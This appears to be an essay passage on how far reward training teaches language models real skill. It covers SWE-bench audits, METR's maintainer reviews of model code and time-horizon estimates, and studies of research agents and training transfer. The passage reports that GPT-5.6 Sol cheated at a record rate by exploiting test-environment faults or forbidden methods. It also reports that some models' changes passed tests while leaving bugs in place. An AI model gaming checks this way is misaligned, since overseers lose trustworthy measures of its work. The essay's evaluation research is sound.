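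Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, disputes that OpenAI has solved half of the prize problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he quotes a passage in the official problem statement that excludes "weak existence" arguments, which show that a series of approximations has some limit but don't establish enough about what the limit is like. Woit says OpenAI's proof is exactly this kind of argument. Arthur Jaffe, who wrote the official statement with Witten, is on the committee that approved the result, so the people best placed to judge seem to disagree with Woit about its importance, although an important step can still fall outside the terms of the prize.

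On 25 November the committee released the rest of the material, marked as unassessed. It includes claims about the theory of quarks and about a "completion" of the Standard Model of particle physics, which are much less secure than the existence theorem. Woit argues in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the "completion" has nothing to do with the Standard Model, because it contains no Higgs field.

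### Acceptance and the source of the ability

In mathematics, these results refute the claim that language models can only produce what raters accept. Before May, most experts believed that the unit distance conjecture was true. A reward model trained on their opinions would probably have scored an argument for the conjecture higher than one against it, yet the language model found a correct disproof. In the Navier–Stokes case, no rater could have marked the answer in advance, and the answer's style could not affect the program that checked it.

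These results are much weaker evidence against the view that reward training is a form of sharpening. Given enough attempts, a finished model could solve an open problem whether rewards taught it new ways of combining techniques or only made it use its existing ones more often.

Researchers could tell these two possibilities apart only by giving the base model the same problems, agents, tools and computing budget as the finished model, and repeating the test after each later stage of training. OpenAI has published no such comparison for its unreleased model and has disclosed little about the model's training. During the Navier–Stokes effort, OpenAI replaced the model with a version that had trained for longer. The proof came after that change, but by then the agents also had more intermediate results and better guidance, so nobody can say how much the extra training contributed.

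Part of the ability may come from how the models are used rather than from training. Abouzaid and colleagues found that academic teams could get better mathematics from models by calling them repeatedly, at considerable cost. People also directed the 10,000 agents, which had a stored copy of the internet and a way to share discoveries. A single copy of the same model, working alone, might never have found the proof.

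The finished proofs don't show what happened inside the model either. OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the 372 families of results, but it hasn't released the model, so outsiders can't check the summaries against the model's internal activity.

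## Practical work where checks are incomplete

Most practical work has no equivalent of a proof checker. Software comes closest, because developers can test a model's code automatically, but the tests are often faulty or incomplete.

### Tests that reject correct code and pass incomplete code

SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of practical programming, has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from a real report of a fault or missing feature. The model gets the report and the project's code from that time, and writes a change. A program then runs tests that the model can't see. Some check that the change fixes the problem, and others check that it breaks nothing else.

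OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve reliably in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required one particular way of writing the solution. One set of tests requires a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix without a function of that name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked features that the description left out. One description covered a single problem, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

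Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own tests of models, had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the tasks were faulty. The 82 tasks put the share at 16% even if the 362 that OpenAI didn't audit have no faults. Epoch AI now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

Faults like these make models look worse than they are, but they also reward memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model recalled it from the project's release notes in its chain of thought. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of some tasks or their original solutions from memory.

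OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that engineers judged 249 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks to be broken, while AI agents supervised by humans identified 200. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the engineers are right, only 482 tasks are sound, so a model that passes 80.3%, or 587 tasks, must pass at least 105 broken ones.

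Some of these passes will be incomplete fixes. For 69 of the tasks (9.4%), the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little. But even a model that passed all 69 would have to pass at least 36 tasks with some other main fault. It could pass those by luck, by following the project's conventions, or by remembering the original code. Using such tests as a reward would partly train the model to guess what the tests' author had in mind, much as a reward model trains it to guess what raters like.

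### What maintainers think of code that passes

An open-source project's maintainers decide which changes to accept, and they care about more than whether the code passes tests. In *Research Update* (2025), METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, compared test results with human review on a small scale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, and its code passed the tests in 38% of attempts. METR's staff then read 15 of the changes and thought none of them were ready to use.

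Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, so the sample of the cases that matter most is tiny. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three broke the project's formatting rules. Only one got the main function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each one, while the original developers had taken 1.3 hours on average to do the tasks from scratch.

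In March, METR (2026) published a larger and fairer comparison. Four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 changes by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change, and METR told them to overlook missing tests. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes.

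METR used that 68% as the standard, so if maintainers would accept a model's changes for 34% of the tasks, for example, the model gets an adjusted score of 50%. By this measure, maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, and models' adjusted scores averaged 24 points lower than their automatic scores.

Maintainers are raters too, and they rejected a third of the human changes, which suggests that their decisions depend partly on taste. METR therefore repeated the analysis with a looser standard, counting a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human changes met this standard, but the models' scores were still only about half their automatic scores.

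A rejection does not necessarily mean that the model failed to solve the problem. Many complaints were about code that ignored the project's style, which may still have fixed the fault. Other changes passed the tests but left the reported fault in place or broke something elsewhere in the project, so they clearly satisfied the check without doing the work.

The maintainers also read 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found an acceptable change for only one task. This may be compatible with OpenAI's audit, though the two seem to conflict. A change that fails a test may be wrong even if the test would also reject some correct solutions, and OpenAI looked only at tasks that a strong model often failed.

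Each model had one attempt and got no comments, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't claim that models are unable to write acceptable code, and it thinks better instructions would remove many of the quality problems.

### One model with three time horizons

METR also measures models by the length of the tasks they can do. It records how long skilled people take over each task, fits a curve to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate this "time horizon" for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results:

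| How METR scored attempts that involved cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Cheating here means reward hacking, such as exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method the task rules out. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

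The same attempts can give three different estimates of a model's time horizon, depending on how METR counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take people 16 hours. It solves three as intended, fails three and cheats on four. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 30% of the time, so its time horizon is shorter than 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer than 16 hours. If METR leaves out those four attempts, the model has solved three of six, or 50%, so the horizon is 16 hours.

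The longest tasks influence the result most, because a strong model passes nearly all the short ones whichever rule applies. When METR left out the attempts with cheating, it had no data for several of the long tasks, so the interval for the middle estimate runs up to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

The rule for scoring attempts that involve cheating determines what the result measures. Counting them as failures measures how often the model does the task as asked, which may understate its ability if it cheats on tasks it could have solved honestly. Excluding them assumes that those tasks were no harder for the model than others of the same length, which overstates its ability if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Counting them as successes measures how well the model satisfies the check.

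METR calls none of the three estimates robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It also warns that the amount of cheating can depend on how the instructions are worded. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result.

A high automatic score can therefore partly reflect skill at passing the check. But even the lowest estimate, which gives the model no credit for the cheating that METR detected, implies that GPT-5.6 Sol can do about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person more than a working day.

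### Research questions without an answer key

Research has no test suite, so Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) relied on researchers' judgment in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other asked how to detect when a table of new data no longer resembles the data a model learned from. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to write a paper on each question. One of the original researchers on each question graded the agents' paper.

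Both graders rejected the papers, giving them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for matters such as a fault in the agent software, a longer deadline and a request for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 colleagues who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

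The agents' first ideas were also sensible and resembled the original researchers' first ideas, but the agents abandoned them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting changed data and, when these failed, concluded that no method of that kind could work. Its grader called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

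The agents also received plenty of criticism. A copy of the model reviewed each draft without seeing how the agent had produced it, and it never recommended acceptance. Its reviews raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started again with a new approach.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents began with appealing claims but dropped them when the evidence didn't support them. If training had taught the agents only to produce what a reader would accept, they would probably have written attractive papers with unsupported findings. In a repeat of one experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol also reported a negative result instead of inventing a positive one, although METR had caught the same model cheating at a record rate. This may be because METR's tasks had an automatic score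 that the model could raise by cheating, while a research question has no such score. The instructions and software also differed, so this explanation is only a guess.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading. The graders might also have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the design. They released the reviews so that other experts can check the verdict, along with the agent's paper for the question whose original paper is now public.

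### How developers reward work without exact checks

A developer who wants to improve research or writing by reinforcement learning needs some way to score it. One approach is a written scoring guide, or rubric, which lists what a good response to a particular prompt should contain. A simple version of the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where c_j is 1 if response y to prompt x meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and w_j is the weight of that criterion. An answer key is the special case with a single criterion, as *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out.

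Suppose a rubric for summarising a medical trial gives a weight of 5 to stating the main result, 3 to mentioning the main limitation, and 2 to staying under 100 words. A summary under 100 words that gives the result but not the limitation scores 0.7. One that meets all three criteria but also makes up a side effect scores 1, because no criterion covers invented side effects. A rubric is a test suite written in ordinary language, and like any test suite it can miss errors it has no check for.

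Training involves far too many responses for people to read, so developers use another language model to judge whether each response meets the criteria. The judge's mistakes then become part of the reward. METR considered how well such judges can replace exact checks to be an important question, and the study by Kirgis and colleagues shows why it is hard to answer. Their AI reviewers rejected two bad papers, but a reviewer that rejects every paper would also have rejected those two.

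Rubrics can also improve on an answer key by penalizing faulty steps in a solution that reaches the right answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of this research, describes work that does so in mathematics. It also reports that combining answer keys for closed problems with rubrics for open questions worked better than either alone.

Another option is to let the model reason before it replies and have an ordinary reward model score the result, much as DeepSeek did in the last round of R1's training. This brings back the weaknesses of human ratings.

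### Whether training in mathematics improves other work

Developers would depend less on these rewards if what a model learned from mathematics carried over to other tasks. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models trained to reason. Many that did well in mathematics had not improved on other tasks, and some had got worse. Whether gains carried over seemed to depend more on the training method than on the model's size or design. The researchers therefore trained two copies of Qwen3-14B on mathematics problems, one by reinforcement learning from an answer key and the other by imitating a stronger model's correct solutions.

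| Test | Base model | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0% | 55.7% | 52.0% |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6% | 57.7% | 55.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7% | 40.7% | 2.3% |

Both copies improved about equally in mathematics, but only the one trained by reinforcement learning kept or improved its other abilities. Its output distribution also stayed closer to the base model's. Some of the low scores probably reflect the form of the answers. HaluEval questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model that guessed would get about half right, and a score of 2.3% suggests that the model often gave no usable answer. All of these tests also have some kind of exact check, so Huan and colleagues found that ability carries over from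 mathematics to other tasks with answer keys, but did not test whether it carries over to tasks without them.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, came closer to addressing the second question. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B with the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts each, but varied the choice of prompts and the reward separately. They tested each copy on mathematics, programming and open-ended requests. For the open-ended requests, a judge model compared the copy's replies with a reference model's.

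| Training prompts and reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval (open-ended replies preferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, answer key | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Web questions, verifier | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 47.8% |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

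Training on mathematics with an answer key improved the open-ended replies. Learning the conversational format can't fully explain the gain, because a copy trained to imitate 5,000 example conversations scored only 2.6%. But the gain was less than half of that from training with a reward model on conversation prompts. Training on 46 times as many checked questions, taken from the web, didn't close the gap, and that model scored 30.3%.

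The copy trained on conversations did about as well on MATH-500 as the copy trained on mathematics, even though its reward was never based on a correct answer. Most of its gain came in the first 1,000 prompts. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may recognise sound reasoning. The speed of the improvement also fits sharpening, especially since random rewards had raised another Qwen model's score on the same benchmark. All three trained copies that Yin and colleagues compared beat the base model on AIME problems with up to 32 attempts, but the base models that Yue and colleagues tested often needed more than 32 attempts to catch up.

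The last column is harder to interpret because it records a judge model's preferences. The reward model had also learned from preferences, so training on its scores may have amounted to training for this measure. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, preferred far fewer replies from every copy but ranked the copies in much the same order. The two judges could still favor the same kind of reply, and nobody checked whether the preferred replies were more accurate or more useful to a person.

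*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.7 Code improved on six outside benchmarks after reinforcement learning on 1,700 tasks written by experts. Four of the benchmarks came out after the researchers had collected the training tasks. The gains ranged from 4.7 to 20 points. The largest was on a benchmark of programs that take hours to build, where the model solved one of 20 tasks before training and five after, a difference that could easily be luck. The researchers also compared the model's work before and after training and found that the training tasks and reward favoured each change in behaviour.

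How much carries over also depends on the training subject. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) finds markedly different patterns after training on different single subjects, and proposes choosing training problems partly by how much they help with other subjects.

### Two ways to read the gap

On one reading, the filter view still holds where checks are weak, because a model learns what its reward measures. Tests measure whether code works, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's passing code mostly worked but lacked documentation. Nobody has an exact check for whether a research direction is worth pursuing, and the agents were poor at judging that. If developers use judge models for this, they may get work that judge models score highly but that isn't worth pursuing.

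The other interpretation is that general ability carries over and the measurements are flawed. Sound code fails faulty tests, maintainers reject changes that their own projects had accepted, and people's work is rarely judged on a single attempt without comments. Huan and colleagues' results suggest that reward training improves more than the skill it rewards, at least on tasks with answer keys.

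Giving models feedback is one way to tell these readings apart. If a model can do the work and the check just didn't cover all of it, telling the model what is missing should be enough. METR expects that this would often work in software, but it didn't let the models revise their changes. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents repeated criticism, and the papers still failed for the reasons the criticism had identified. In research, then, the shortfall looks more like a missing ability than a learned habit of pleasing raters, since the agents satisfied neither the AI nor the human reviewers.

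Such gaps can also shrink. In METR's comparison, many more of Claude 4 Opus's changes than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in quality, which the benchmark's tests don't measure. General ability could have carried over to code quality, or Anthropic could have started to reward tidier code. METR's data can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't cover how Anthropic trained the models.
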